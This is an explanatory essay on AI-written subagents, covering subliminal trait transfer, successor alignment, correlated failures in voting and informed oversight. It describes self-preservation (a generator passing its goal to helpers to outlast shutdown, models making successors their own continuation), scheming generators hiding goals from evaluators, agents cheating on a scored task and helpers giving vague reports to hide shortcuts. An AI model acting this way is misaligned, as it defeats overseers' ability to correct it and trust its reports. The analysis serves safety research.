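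The varied requests included advice and tutoring, so a response could pass the filter and still lean slightly towards bad advice. The mathematics results are closer to the number experiment and less than half as large. Aliev and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. That probably isn't the main reason misalignment rose in the mathematics experiment, because students trained by an aligned teacher on the same sorts of data became less misaligned.

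To separate the teacher's effect from the text's, Askin and colleagues also had one model write the responses and another, the teacher, supply the probabilities. The two models had been trained on different kinds of bad answers. When the teacher had been trained on bad medical tutoring, the students were misaligned about 52% of the time, regardless of which model wrote the responses. When the teacher had been trained on bad summaries of sports material, the rate was 13% to 16%. The data affected how much the student picked up, but what it picked up depended mainly on the teacher, so checking the text alone would have missed the teacher's influence.

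The effect also works in reverse. When misaligned students learned from an aligned teacher on the varied requests, all three methods brought them back close to the original model's behaviour. Misaligned teachers never changed their students as completely. Askin and colleagues suggest this is because the models had extensive safety training before the experiment, so the aligned teacher only had to restore something already there. A network written from scratch would have no safety training to restore.

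### What carries over to written weights

These experiments show that a model can acquire a trait that nobody rewarded, mentioned or left in the data. A subagent's score on its assigned job might not reveal such a trait.

These results don't show that a generator leaves traces of its own traits in the weights it writes. The derivation compares two networks with matching weights, one of which learns from the other's outputs. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote didn't have weights matching Astra's and wasn't trained on Astra's outputs, so the derivation gives no reason to expect, or to rule out, any other resemblance between them.

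Some hypernetworks come closer to the number experiment, where a model given an instruction teaches a copy that wasn't given it. Doc-to-LoRA, vSFT and Pathmanathan and Huang's safety-policy system all learn to write adapters that make a base model respond as it would with some text in its prompt. If the model that supplied the example responses had an unnoticed trait, the hypernetwork might learn to write that trait into its adapters.

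The guarantee in the derivation doesn't cover this case, though, because the hypernetwork limits how the adapter can change. In the two-weight example, the student's step was proportional to $(1,0.5)$. If a hypernetwork could change only the second weight, the step would be $(0,0.5)$, and its overlap with the teacher's change of $(0.3,-0.1)$ would be $-0.05$, so the written network would move away from the teacher. We don't know whether real hypernetworks help or hinder a trait in this way, because none of the subliminal learning experiments described here included one.

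The risk is clearer if a generator also trains what it writes. Suppose the warehouse AI writes an adapter for a copy of its own base model, then improves it by training it on thousands of its own answers about delivery routes. This is ordinary distillation between closely related models, where Tang and colleagues found the strongest transfer through numbers. The company could read every answer, find nothing about printed labels, and still get a routing helper that had picked up some of the AI's attitude to them.

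## Would a misaligned generator give its subagents its own goals?

So far, flaws have reached subagents without the generator trying to spread them. Now suppose the generator is a capable agent that plans ahead, pursues its operative objective $G$, and decides what each subagent should be like. For example, the warehouse AI, which pursues printed labels, is about to write its subagents. They might inherit that goal, drift towards a goal the AI never intended, or have no lasting goals at all.

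Nobody has run this experiment, so the arguments are theoretical. Most of them concern an AI that builds a more capable replacement for itself, and need some adjusting to apply to subagents. They also describe AIs as wanting and fearing things. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) says readers can take such words as metaphors, because a capable system that pursues goals will act as if it had these mental states.

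### Why the AI might pass on its own goal

An agent that pursues a goal $G$ will usually get more of it if its subagents pursue $G$ too. The agent also has some advantages that its makers lacked: it may have access to its own weights, it can run copies of itself as often as it likes, and it must know a lot about how networks work if it can write useful ones. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* (If Anyone Builds It) suggests that AIs may eventually understand their own weights well enough to edit them, but warns that they would make the changes they preferred, which might not be the ones people want.

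A misaligned goal may also be easier to pass on than the intended one, because it can be simpler. "Print as many labels as possible" is a single short goal, while the company has several goals that sometimes conflict.

*Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario*, a forum post about a published scenario of rapid AI progress, proposes another advantage, which is that an AI could build itself into its successor as an adviser. The older model would probably be much smaller, so the successor could consult it many times while planning and check each plan against the older model's goals. The post concludes that this would align the successor to whatever values the older AI had, and that such alignment would be nearly useless to people.

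This works less well for helpers, which are usually smaller than their generator. A helper could instead send difficult decisions back to the generator, but then the generator would do more of the work.

There is a little evidence about what current models would choose. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) asked models what they would do with a successor they were developing. Ordinary models chose to hand it to the operator 96% of the time and to make it their own continuation 4% of the time. Among variants trained to identify with different things, those that identified with their model family, their goal or their preferences chose to make it their continuation 48%, 44% and 43% of the time, respectively. They also sometimes chose to make it their subordinate, which ordinary models never did.

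In a second scenario, the successor's objective was already fixed, and the models only decided which self-conceptions to include in its training. Depending on the variant, 67% to 88% of responses raised the model's own self-conception to half of the total. So a model can favour passing on something of itself, at least when it answers questions about a hypothetical successor. But a self-conception isn't an objective, and the experiment didn't test whether the models would succeed in passing theirs on.

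### Why it might fail

Salib argues that an AI would find it about as hard to align another AI as people do. In his example, people train an AI to make paper clips. Bending metal into the right shape earns rewards, so the AI comes to value bending. It then builds a more capable AI and trains it with the same scoring rule. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster than bending them, and comes to value casting. The new AI makes more paper clips, but the first AI values bending, so by its own standard the new one is a dangerous failure.

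The first AI could easily copy the scoring rule, which is a piece of code. Its own goal is spread across billions of weights, and it may be no better at reading them than its makers were. Salib supports this with a real system that learned to collect keys and open chests in a simulated world. Only opened chests earned rewards, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was always useful. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the system still tried to collect all the keys.

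The warehouse AI could make the same mistake by assuming that its goal is the official one, orders marked as shipped, and training a helper on that score. The helper might then learn to edit the shipping records without printing anything, which would be bad under both $G$ and the intended objective $U$.

Writing the weights directly would remove one source of this problem, because the helper wouldn't have to work out its goal from rewards, but the AI would still need to know what to write. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent that can't say exactly what it wants will struggle to guarantee that a successor will help it get that. In a forum discussion of his paper, Salib doubted that an AI could predict a change in its successor's values in time to stop, unless it had solved interpretability (explaining what a network's weights do) and could closely monitor the relevant weights.

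The AI wouldn't have to understand its goal if it copied all its weights into the helper. But the two might still conflict if the goal refers to the AI itself. If an AI wants to bend as much metal as possible *itself*, its copy would compete with it for the metal. Salib expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not what others do. The warehouse AI might be an exception, since the company counted every order in the building.

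Salib thinks a capable AI would probably recognize that its successors could turn against it and wait to build them. His reason is that recognizing this danger is easier than improving AI, which is easier than solving alignment. Drift is therefore most likely if the AI misjudges its methods or believes it can't wait.

Competition makes both more likely. If 100 AIs consider building a helper and 95 correctly decide that they can't do it safely, the five that go ahead will be overconfident or won't care. An AI may also build a helper because a rival would otherwise get there first. Salib thinks AIs might resist such a race better than people do, since they could show each other their code or predict what an exact copy of themselves would do. That wouldn't help the warehouse AI much if its managers told it to have the helpers running by a set deadline.

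### Why it might not want a second agent

Both arguments apply only if the AI tries to give its helpers $G$, but it may be better off writing narrow tools. The routing helper can serve $G$ without sharing it, because the AI decides which shelves to send it and what to do with the answer. A tool that stops after each request also has no reason to resist being replaced.

Gans (2017), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, models the risk that an AI takes when it makes a second agent. In his model, every agent has a strength, and a stronger agent can take all the resources of a weaker one. An AI that makes paper clips can improve itself only by switching on specialized "offspring" AIs. It has a control problem if three conditions hold:

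- The offspring and its maker have different interests.
- The offspring wants more resources than its maker, and everyone no stronger than its maker, holds.
- The offspring is stronger than its maker.

An AI that specializes in gaining power meets all three conditions, so it would take everything and leave nothing for paper clips. Gans concludes that the paper-clip AI would therefore never switch that AI on.

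The model assumes drift instead of explaining it, since the power-seeking AI cares only about power and its maker has no way to give it another goal. Salib calls the assumptions contestable, but the three conditions are useful for thinking about helpers. The routing helper doesn't seek resources and has no strength, so it doesn't threaten the warehouse AI, even if it sometimes picks a bad route.

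Whether a tool is the better choice depends on what the AI loses by not having an agent. Suppose that, measured in thousands of printed labels a month, a tool is worth $v_T$ to the AI. An agent is worth $v_A$ if it pursues $G$ and costs $L$ if it drifts, and the probability of drift is $p$. The agent is the better choice if

$$(1-p)\,v_A - pL > v_T, \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{v_A-v_T}{v_A+L}$$

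The table gives three invented cases in which a faithful agent is worth 10.

| Job | Value of a tool | Cost of drift | The AI should choose an agent if the chance of drift is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief job, helper has access to the whole warehouse | 7 | 20 | 10% |
| Brief job, helper is easy to switch off | 7 | 2 | 25% |
| Job that runs for months, helper is easy to switch off | 2 | 2 | 67% |

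The argument for writing tools, meaning helpers with no goals, is strong when a job is brief or a drifting helper could do a lot of damage. It is weaker for a purchasing helper that has to negotiate for months and respond to events the AI didn't foresee. It also assumes that the AI can write such a tool. If the helper is an adapter on a language model that already behaves like an agent, the AI would have to remove or suppress any goals the model already pursues.

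### Are helpers easier to align than successors?

Most of these arguments concern what elifland and niplav's *Successor alignment* calls the successor alignment problem, which is how an AI can build a more capable AI aligned to itself. A more capable successor is useful because it finds strategies its builder wouldn't have thought of, and this is also how Salib's second AI came to prefer casting. But a subagent often only has to do a job the generator already understands.

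*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, supports this distinction. Redwood expects less capable AIs to be easier to align, partly because they are easier to oversee on a given task. It is discussing people overseeing AIs that are roughly as capable as human experts, but the same reason applies when an AI oversees a weaker helper. The generator can check the helper's answers, test it on difficult cases and rewrite it if it fails.

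This advantage has limits. A helper that is less capable than its generator overall can still be better at its own job, which is the reason for specializing. The warehouse AI may be unable to tell whether an expert purchasing helper accepted a high price for a good reason. Hubinger and colleagues' argument about limited computation also suggests that a small network may have room only for a crude version of $G$.

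The generator can also change after it writes the helper. Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. If the warehouse AI keeps learning and comes to care about scanned parcels instead of printed labels, a helper it wrote perfectly last year will still pursue a goal the AI no longer has.

A weaker helper is therefore probably easier for the generator to align. But the generator might not try very hard, because a weak helper that drifts is only an inconvenience. It might take great care over a powerful successor and very little over its thousandth purchasing helper. Drift could then be more common among helpers than successors, though a drifting helper would usually do less damage.

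### Could a roughly aligned AI improve what it builds?

If an AI can pass on a bad goal, it might also pass on a good one, or even a better one than its own. Redwood Research hopes this will happen if people let AIs do almost all the work of developing further AIs and managing the risks. If the first AIs are sufficiently aligned, competent and wise, they would make the next ones more so. Redwood calls the range of starting points where this works a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first AIs are outside the basin, later generations would tend to get worse, or at least not reliably better.

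For example, suppose the first AI is misaligned in 10% of important decisions. Each new AI corrects 40% of the misalignment it would have inherited, but its construction adds new misalignment in another 1% of decisions. The share of misaligned decisions falls from 10% to 7%, then 5.2%, and eventually settles at 2.5%. If each new AI corrected nothing, the share would rise by one percentage point with each generation.

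Subagents benefit less from this process than successors do. All of a generator's subagents are only one step away from it, so in the example they would be misaligned in 7% of decisions, however many there were. That rate would fall further only if the generator learned from its subagents' mistakes or the subagents wrote subagents of their own.

Redwood considers something like the basin fairly likely to exist, but doesn't know how hard it is to reach. It guesses that the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks, given a good start and about a month's lead over outside dangers such as rival AI projects. That estimate assumes that the first AIs aren't schemers, meaning AIs that pretend to cooperate while working against the people in charge. A schemer wouldn't be in the basin, because it wouldn't aim to bring the next AI closer to $U$.

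An honest AI could also fail to align the AIs it builds. Alignment work is open-ended, and people often can't check whether an AI has done it well. Competition may leave the AI too little time. Alignment may also need much more research than capability does at every stage, so each new AI arrives before anyone knows how to align it.

*Outer Alignment is the Necessary Compliment to AI 2027′s Best Case Scenario* gives a rough calculation of why checking might not be enough. Suppose that half of an AI's possible problems are easy to notice, and that developers reject 99 models before they find one with none of these. If the hidden problems are just as hard to avoid, the chosen model has only about a 1% chance of being free of them too. The post expresses uncertainty about how seriously to take this calculation, which probably overstates the risk, since a method that fixes visible problems may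 also fix some hidden ones.

### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested whether fixes for visible problems carry over. The researchers assigned AI agents to correct ten alignment failures in other models. The work was part of a fellowship at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models.

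| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Agrees with a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that someone has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Follows instructions hidden in the material it is working on |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain an unnecessary advantage |
| Deception | States something it knows to be false when under pressure |
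| Hallucination | Makes claims that the source it was given doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a method for training a small model with 2 to 7 billion weights, and wrote the code. Training was limited to about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agents shared their findings and tried again.

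The score for each test $b$ was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed}(b)=\frac{\text{score}_b-\text{baseline}_b}{1-\text{baseline}_b}$$

A model that improved from 60% to 80% would close half of the gap. The agents had three to five tests per failure and tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test, which favors methods that work on every test. If a method closed 0.5 of the gap on two tests but only 0.04 on a third, its geometric mean would be about 0.22, while its ordinary average would be about 0.35.

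For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also improved the model on another test that the agents hadn't seen. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times as large. An AI auditor also invented new situations to provoke each failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. The trained models scored better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and conversation length. But when the agents had only one test to optimize, the improvement didn't generalize.

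Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 experienced researchers, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while each of the agents' winning methods was the best of roughly 150.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet could choose only the training data. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of about 2,400 examples that brought the model's alignment score to 65%. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

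These tests only approximate how a model behaves in real use, and the researchers didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. The methods may also have had side effects. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check for lost ability could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. The agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. None of these attempts became a reported result.

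The study shows that one AI can substantially change the behaviour of another, including a somewhat more capable one. The agents did this by choosing data and writing training programs that produced the new weights, rather than by writing the weights directly.

The agents also weren't passing on their own goals. The researchers chose the targets and barred the agents from training a model on their own answers, which blocked one way for the agents' traits to spread, including the unintended transmission described earlier. The agents had good tests for the behaviour they were supposed to produce, and a misaligned generator would have to provide such tests for $G$. The warehouse AI could easily count labels, but if that were its only measure, it might get a helper that does well on it in testing and pursues something else later. Testing a helper would be even harder if the generator couldn't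 describe or measure its goal.

### Three kinds of misaligned generator

Which outcome is most likely depends on how the generator is misaligned.

If the AI's goal is a slightly wrong proxy, as in the warehouse, it seems most likely to pass that goal on to any helper that needs one. Proxies tend to be easy to measure, which is often why the AI learned them in training, and the AI has no reason to hide what it is doing. It may believe that printed labels are what the company wants. Redwood's hope fits this kind of generator best, since an AI that is trying to help might accept a correction and rewrite its helpers. It could even write a helper that is better than itself, if it misreads the company's written instructions in its own work but copies them faithfully into the helper.

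A generator with a hidden goal knows that $G$ differs from $U$ and is trying to hide this. Every helper that shares $G$ is another network that might reveal it, so the generator has a strong reason to write obedient helpers that don't share it. The reporting helper, for example, could honestly summarize the figures it receives while the generator chooses which figures to send. But if the generator expects people to shut it down or replace it, passing on $G$ would be worth the risk, because a helper that shares $G$ could keep pursuing it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tests models for a similar inclination. One of its questions offers them the option of aligning a successor to their own values while making it appear to evaluators to follow the official specification.

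A generator with inconsistent goals is the most likely to produce drift. Suppose the warehouse AI pursues printed labels when it reads the shipping dashboard and low costs when it reads invoices. It has no single $G$ to write down, so the goal a helper gets may depend on what the AI was reading when it wrote the weights. If the AI pursues labels 70% of the time and low costs the other 30%, two helpers written at unrelated moments have a $2\times0.7\times0.3=42\%$ chance of getting different goals. Each would then always pursue a goal that its generator pursued only some of the time, and the two would conflict whenever a cheap delivery was also slow.

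## Do many subagents give protection if one generator wrote them all?

A company that can't fully trust any single subagent might have the generator write five for the same job, then act on the majority answer. This redundancy works well if the subagents fail independently, meaning that a failure in one doesn't make a failure in another more likely, but badly if they share a source of failure. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail because of one shared source, and the generator could be such a source for the subagents.

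Nobody has measured how often subagents written by an AI agent fail together. The evidence here comes from probability theory, from experiments on programs and language models, and from small weight generators.

### A vote among five subagents

Here is an invented example. The warehouse AI writes five subagents that each judge whether an order was delivered, and the company accepts the majority's answer. Each subagent is wrong about 10% of orders. If they fail independently, the chance that at least three are wrong about the same order is

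$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.1^{k}\,0.9^{5-k}\approx 0.0086$$

The majority is therefore wrong about 0.86% of orders, which is much better than any one subagent.

Now suppose a flaw in the generator makes all five wrong about the same 5% of orders, perhaps those with a printed label and a broken-down truck. Each subagent is still wrong 10% of the time overall, so it must fail independently on a share $q$ of the other orders, where $0.05+0.95q=0.10$. That makes $q$ about 5.3%. At least three subagents are wrong about 0.13% of these other orders, so the majority's overall error rate is

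$$0.05+0.95\times0.0013\approx0.051$$

| Number of subagents | Majority wrong if failures are independent | Majority wrong with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.1% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.0% |

Adding subagents never brings the last column below 5%, because every subagent is wrong about those orders. The shared flaw also makes agreement less reassuring. With five subagents, a unanimous vote is wrong about 6.5% of the time, while a split vote is wrong about 0.6% of the time, because the shared flaw never produces a split.

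One advantage of the shared flaw is that the company can learn a lot from a single mistake. Suppose it phones a customer and learns that one subagent was wrong about an order. The chance that the shared flaw affected that order rises from 5% to $0.05/0.10=50\%$. If a second subagent was also wrong about it, the chance rises to 95%. If the subagents failed independently, the company would learn nothing about the others from one subagent's mistake.

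The company can also correct the generator and have it rewrite all five subagents. If this adds no new flaw, the majority's error rate falls from 5.1% to 0.13%. But somebody has to phone the customer first, and a company that relies on unanimous votes may see no reason to call.

Voting therefore protects better against drift than against inherited flaws. Subagents that drift in different directions can outvote one another's mistakes, but subagents that have all inherited the same flaw, or all drifted in the same direction, will agree, so the vote won't correct them.

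### Programs written by different people

Separate authors don't guarantee independent failures. In N-version programming, several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and a voter compares the outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that these programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million test cases and compared the results with those of a separate reference program.

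The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true when a computer rounds its numbers. The shared faults appeared in programs from both universities, so being taught together doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. They also suggest that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the faults that survive testing would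 be the ones a vote is least able to fix.

Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had already cautioned that their result came from one fairly small program and didn't mean the method never works.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They used 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of the million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Many agents had made the same mistake of calculating the circle passing through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them.

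Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 cases for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, more than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which a vote can easily overrule. The worst groups of three still failed in 419 cases. Voting therefore removed the unusual mistakes but left many of the shared ones.

### Do different language models make the same mistakes?

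*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models in a set of 71 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choices. In a set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

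Such agreement can make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote gives no way to tell which one.

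Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models, from 21 providers, were wrong on the same 17 of 330 maths problems. This puts a floor of 5.2% on the error rate of any vote among those models. Because there were so few such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

Chen also shows why it isn't enough to measure how often pairs of models fail together. Suppose three voters are each wrong half the time, and any two of them are wrong together a quarter of the time. With those same pairwise figures, all three could be wrong together a quarter of the time, or never. For the 67 real models, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise figures predicted that all of them would fail on 2.3% of the problems, less than half the observed rate.

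The overlap is far from complete, though. In *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' failures on calculation problems had pairwise correlations of about 0.38 to 0.65, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means that two models fail on exactly the same problems. All of these studies also measure only wrong answers, and models that make similar mistakes about geometry or law could still pursue different objectives.

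### Why one generator's networks might be more alike

The students who wrote the 27 programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment shared little more than a specification. Subagents from one generator can also share the generator's training, any base model they are built on, and the AI's own description of the job, so they are more like programs all written by one student.

The closest measurements compare a single language model with a mixture of models. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 models to estimate quantities that are hard to look up. Across questions, the errors in two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for answers from different models. A standard formula converts a correlation $\rho$ among $N$ voters into the number of independent voters that would be equally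 useful:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Thirty answers from one model were worth about 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models were worth about 1.65. Averaging thirty answers from one model reduced its error by a median of only 1.7%. Letting the copies debate made their answers much more similar but left the error they shared almost unchanged.

Those copies had identical weights, whereas separately written subagents would not. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested a closer case, two judges trained from the same base model with different random seeds. Their errors correlated at 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. The shared origin still mattered, though much less than in the estimation experiment, which used a different kind of task.

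Weight generators could fall anywhere in this range. Fehr and Torr's hypernetwork builds every network from the same eight patterns of weights, so a bad pattern could affect all of them. P-diff's networks cluster around one average. By contrast, a generator that copies a different checkpoint each time would produce networks that fail together about as often as those checkpoints do.

### Making the voters less alike

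A developer can train a generator to produce more varied networks. *A Generative Model for Sampling High-Performance and Diverse Weights for Neural Networks* (2019) does this by adding a second term to the hypernetwork's loss:

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{accuracy}}+L_{\text{diversity}}$$

The diversity term rewards the hypernetwork for spreading its networks' weights over a wider range, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters in comparison. The wider spread makes some of the networks less accurate. *HyperGAN* (2019) reports that its generated digit-recognizing networks had more varied weights than networks trained from different random starting points, so one generator doesn't have to produce near-identical weights.

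However, varied weights may not produce varied mistakes. *Generating Neural Networks with Neural Networks* (2018) warns that a hypernetwork could mostly vary the parts of a network that barely affect the next layer. The loss would then measure high diversity even though the subagents behaved alike. Even varied behaviour might not help if all the subagents pursued printed labels, only in different ways.

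Voters from different companies can also make the same mistakes. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), using an auditor from another model family didn't reduce the errors it shared with the original judge. Replacing the judge's verdicts with a second system's gained 10 percentage points when the two systems' errors were least similar and 3 when they were most similar. This pattern comes from only six setups, but it suggests that a company should choose voters by testing which mistakes they share.

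Protection also depends on how many votes one generator controls. In the invented example, suppose only two of the five subagents come from the flawed generator, and the other three fail independently 10% of the time. The majority's error rate falls from 5.1% to about 1.8%. If three come from the flawed generator, the error rate can't fall below 5%, however good the other two are.

### Would all the subagents be equally misaligned?

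Evan Hubinger has argued that advanced AIs will probably be similar in how aligned they are, even across organizations. He expects training an advanced system to cost far more than running it, so most organizations would use copies or adapted versions of an existing one. Organizations that trained their own would probably imitate a method that had already worked. He also argues that AIs that helped build later AIs would tend to pass on their alignment, whether good or bad.

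If Hubinger is right, people can't count on well-aligned AIs to restrain misaligned ones, because the two are unlikely to exist at the same time. Misaligned AIs with similar goals might also coordinate more easily, and could wait to act together until people were unable to stop them. His argument seems even more plausible for subagents that one generator wrote than for AIs from competing companies.

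The most serious objection is that similar training methods don't guarantee similar alignment. Two systems built from the same model can be fine-tuned very differently for their jobs, which may change what they pursue. Hubinger replies that once a system is general enough, fine-tuning mostly determines which task it does, without changing whether it is aligned.

For current models, the evidence favours the objection. Fine-tuning substantially changed how safely models behaved in the experiments by Aliev and colleagues and by Askin and colleagues. Hubinger's reply may hold better for future systems with more coherent goals, but those experiments can't test whether it does.

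Subagents with different jobs could therefore differ in alignment even if one generator wrote them all. They could also behave differently and still have the same flaw, like the delivery planners whose task terms sometimes hid a fault in their shared weights. The objection is weakest for voting, because subagents that vote on the same question have the same job and probably very similar instructions.

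## Could the generator audit its subagents, and would it report faithfully?

The warehouse managers can't read neural networks, so they might ask the AI that wrote the helpers to check them. The AI chose the weights and can run each helper any number of times. But its report is useful only if it can find the helpers' flaws and would tell the managers about them.

No published experiment has had a misaligned generator audit networks it wrote. The evidence on whether it could do so comes from theory and from studies of small networks and trained adapters. The evidence on whether it would report faithfully comes mostly from argument and from studies of how AI models judge one another's work.

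### Writing a network without understanding it

A hypernetwork can't explain the weights it writes. It outputs a list of numbers, and its training doesn't require it to predict how they will affect the model on other tasks. For example, the vSFT paper found an adapter's side effects by testing the adapted model, not from the hypernetwork.

A general-purpose model that works out a rule and then writes it as weights is better placed to audit them, because it can compare the weights with the rule. The two AI models that translated one of GPT-6 Astra's Breakout networks back into Python did something close to an audit. But there is no short rule for recognizing handwritten digits, so a network that does this can't be checked the same way. If the warehouse AI needs a helper for a job like that, it will have to judge the helper mainly by its behaviour.

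### Informed oversight

Even an auditor that is much more capable than a helper can misjudge the helper if it lacks information that extra intelligence may not supply. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, studied this problem under the name informed oversight. Taylor (2016) illustrates it with an AI that writes novels. The AI may be less intelligent than its human reader and still plagiarize a book the reader doesn't know, with enough changes to defeat a text search. The reader would notice the plagiarism immediately if they saw the two books side by side.

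The warehouse AI could face the same problem with a helper that forecasts sales. Suppose the helper just repeats last year's figures with small changes. In an ordinary year its forecasts look fine, and an auditor that sees only the forecasts has little reason to object. An auditor that examines the weights might notice that this year's sales don't affect the helper's output.

*Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a page on LessWrong's wiki, gives a more formal version. A strong agent oversees a weak one by rewarding its actions, and wants the rewards to lead the weak agent to do its best by the overseer's objective. The reward can be an estimate of an action's value with many errors and still work, as long as it is "efficient" relative to the weak agent, which roughly means that the weak agent can't predict the errors. The plagiarist gets too high a reward because it knows something about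 the book that the reader doesn't.

Here, the generator is the overseer, and its objective is $G$. A complete solution to informed oversight would therefore let the generator hold its subagents to $G$, whether or not $G$ matches the intended objective $U$.

Taylor describes Christiano's suggestion that a system should produce a report with each action to help the overseer evaluate that action. A system that writes novels, for example, could list the books it borrowed from. But nobody knows what form the report should take in general. A list of borrowed books would reveal plagiarism but miss other offences the overseer hadn't thought of.

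The system also needs a reason to write a good report. One idea is to make its reward the overseer's evaluation of the action plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this is a problem when a good explanation would lower the evaluation. Suppose a helper's total reward is $E+\lambda I$, where $E$ is the evaluation, $I$ is the informativeness of the explanation, and $\lambda$ sets how much explanations count. These invented figures cover two situations.

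| Situation | Option | $E$ | $I$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The helper has taken a bad shortcut | Explain it fully | 4 | 3 |
| The helper has taken a bad shortcut | Explain it vaguely | 9 | 1 |
| The helper is choosing a route | Good route that is hard to explain | 9 | 1 |
| The helper is choosing a route | Worse route that is easy to explain | 6 | 3 |

The helper earns more by admitting the shortcut only if $\lambda$ is above 2.5, but once $\lambda$ is above 1.5, it earns more by choosing the worse route. So in this example, no value of $\lambda$ gets the company both an honest explanation and the better route.

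The warehouse AI has some advantages over Taylor's reader. It can look inside the helper and consult any record it kept of why it chose the weights. But it could lose much of these advantages if it wrote 1,000 candidates and kept the one that did best in its audit, since that candidate might have done best only because of a flaw in the audit.

### What passing tests can establish

Demski and Garrabrant use an extreme example to show how little testing can prove about an arbitrary program. Suppose a program should only ever print 1, and printing 0 would be a catastrophe. An auditor can watch its output but can't understand its code. How many 1s does the auditor need to see before trusting it?

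Let $W_p$ be the time until program $p$ first prints 0, so $W_p$ is infinite for a trustworthy program. Let $BB(L)$ be the largest finite $W_p$ among programs of length $L$. An auditor who wanted to be certain that a program of length $L$ was trustworthy would have to watch it for at least that long. $BB(L)$ is a form of the Busy Beaver function, which grows faster than any function a computer can calculate. A few extra characters can turn a program that waits ten steps into one that waits a billion, and more cleverly written programs of the same length can wait far longer.

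Looking at the average program doesn't help much. There are exponentially many programs of length $L$, so even if all the others were easy to judge, the average wait would be about

$$\frac{BB(L)}{\exp(L)}$$

This still grows faster than any computable function. Requiring programs to reach their answers quickly doesn't help either, because a slightly longer program can delay the first 0 even further.

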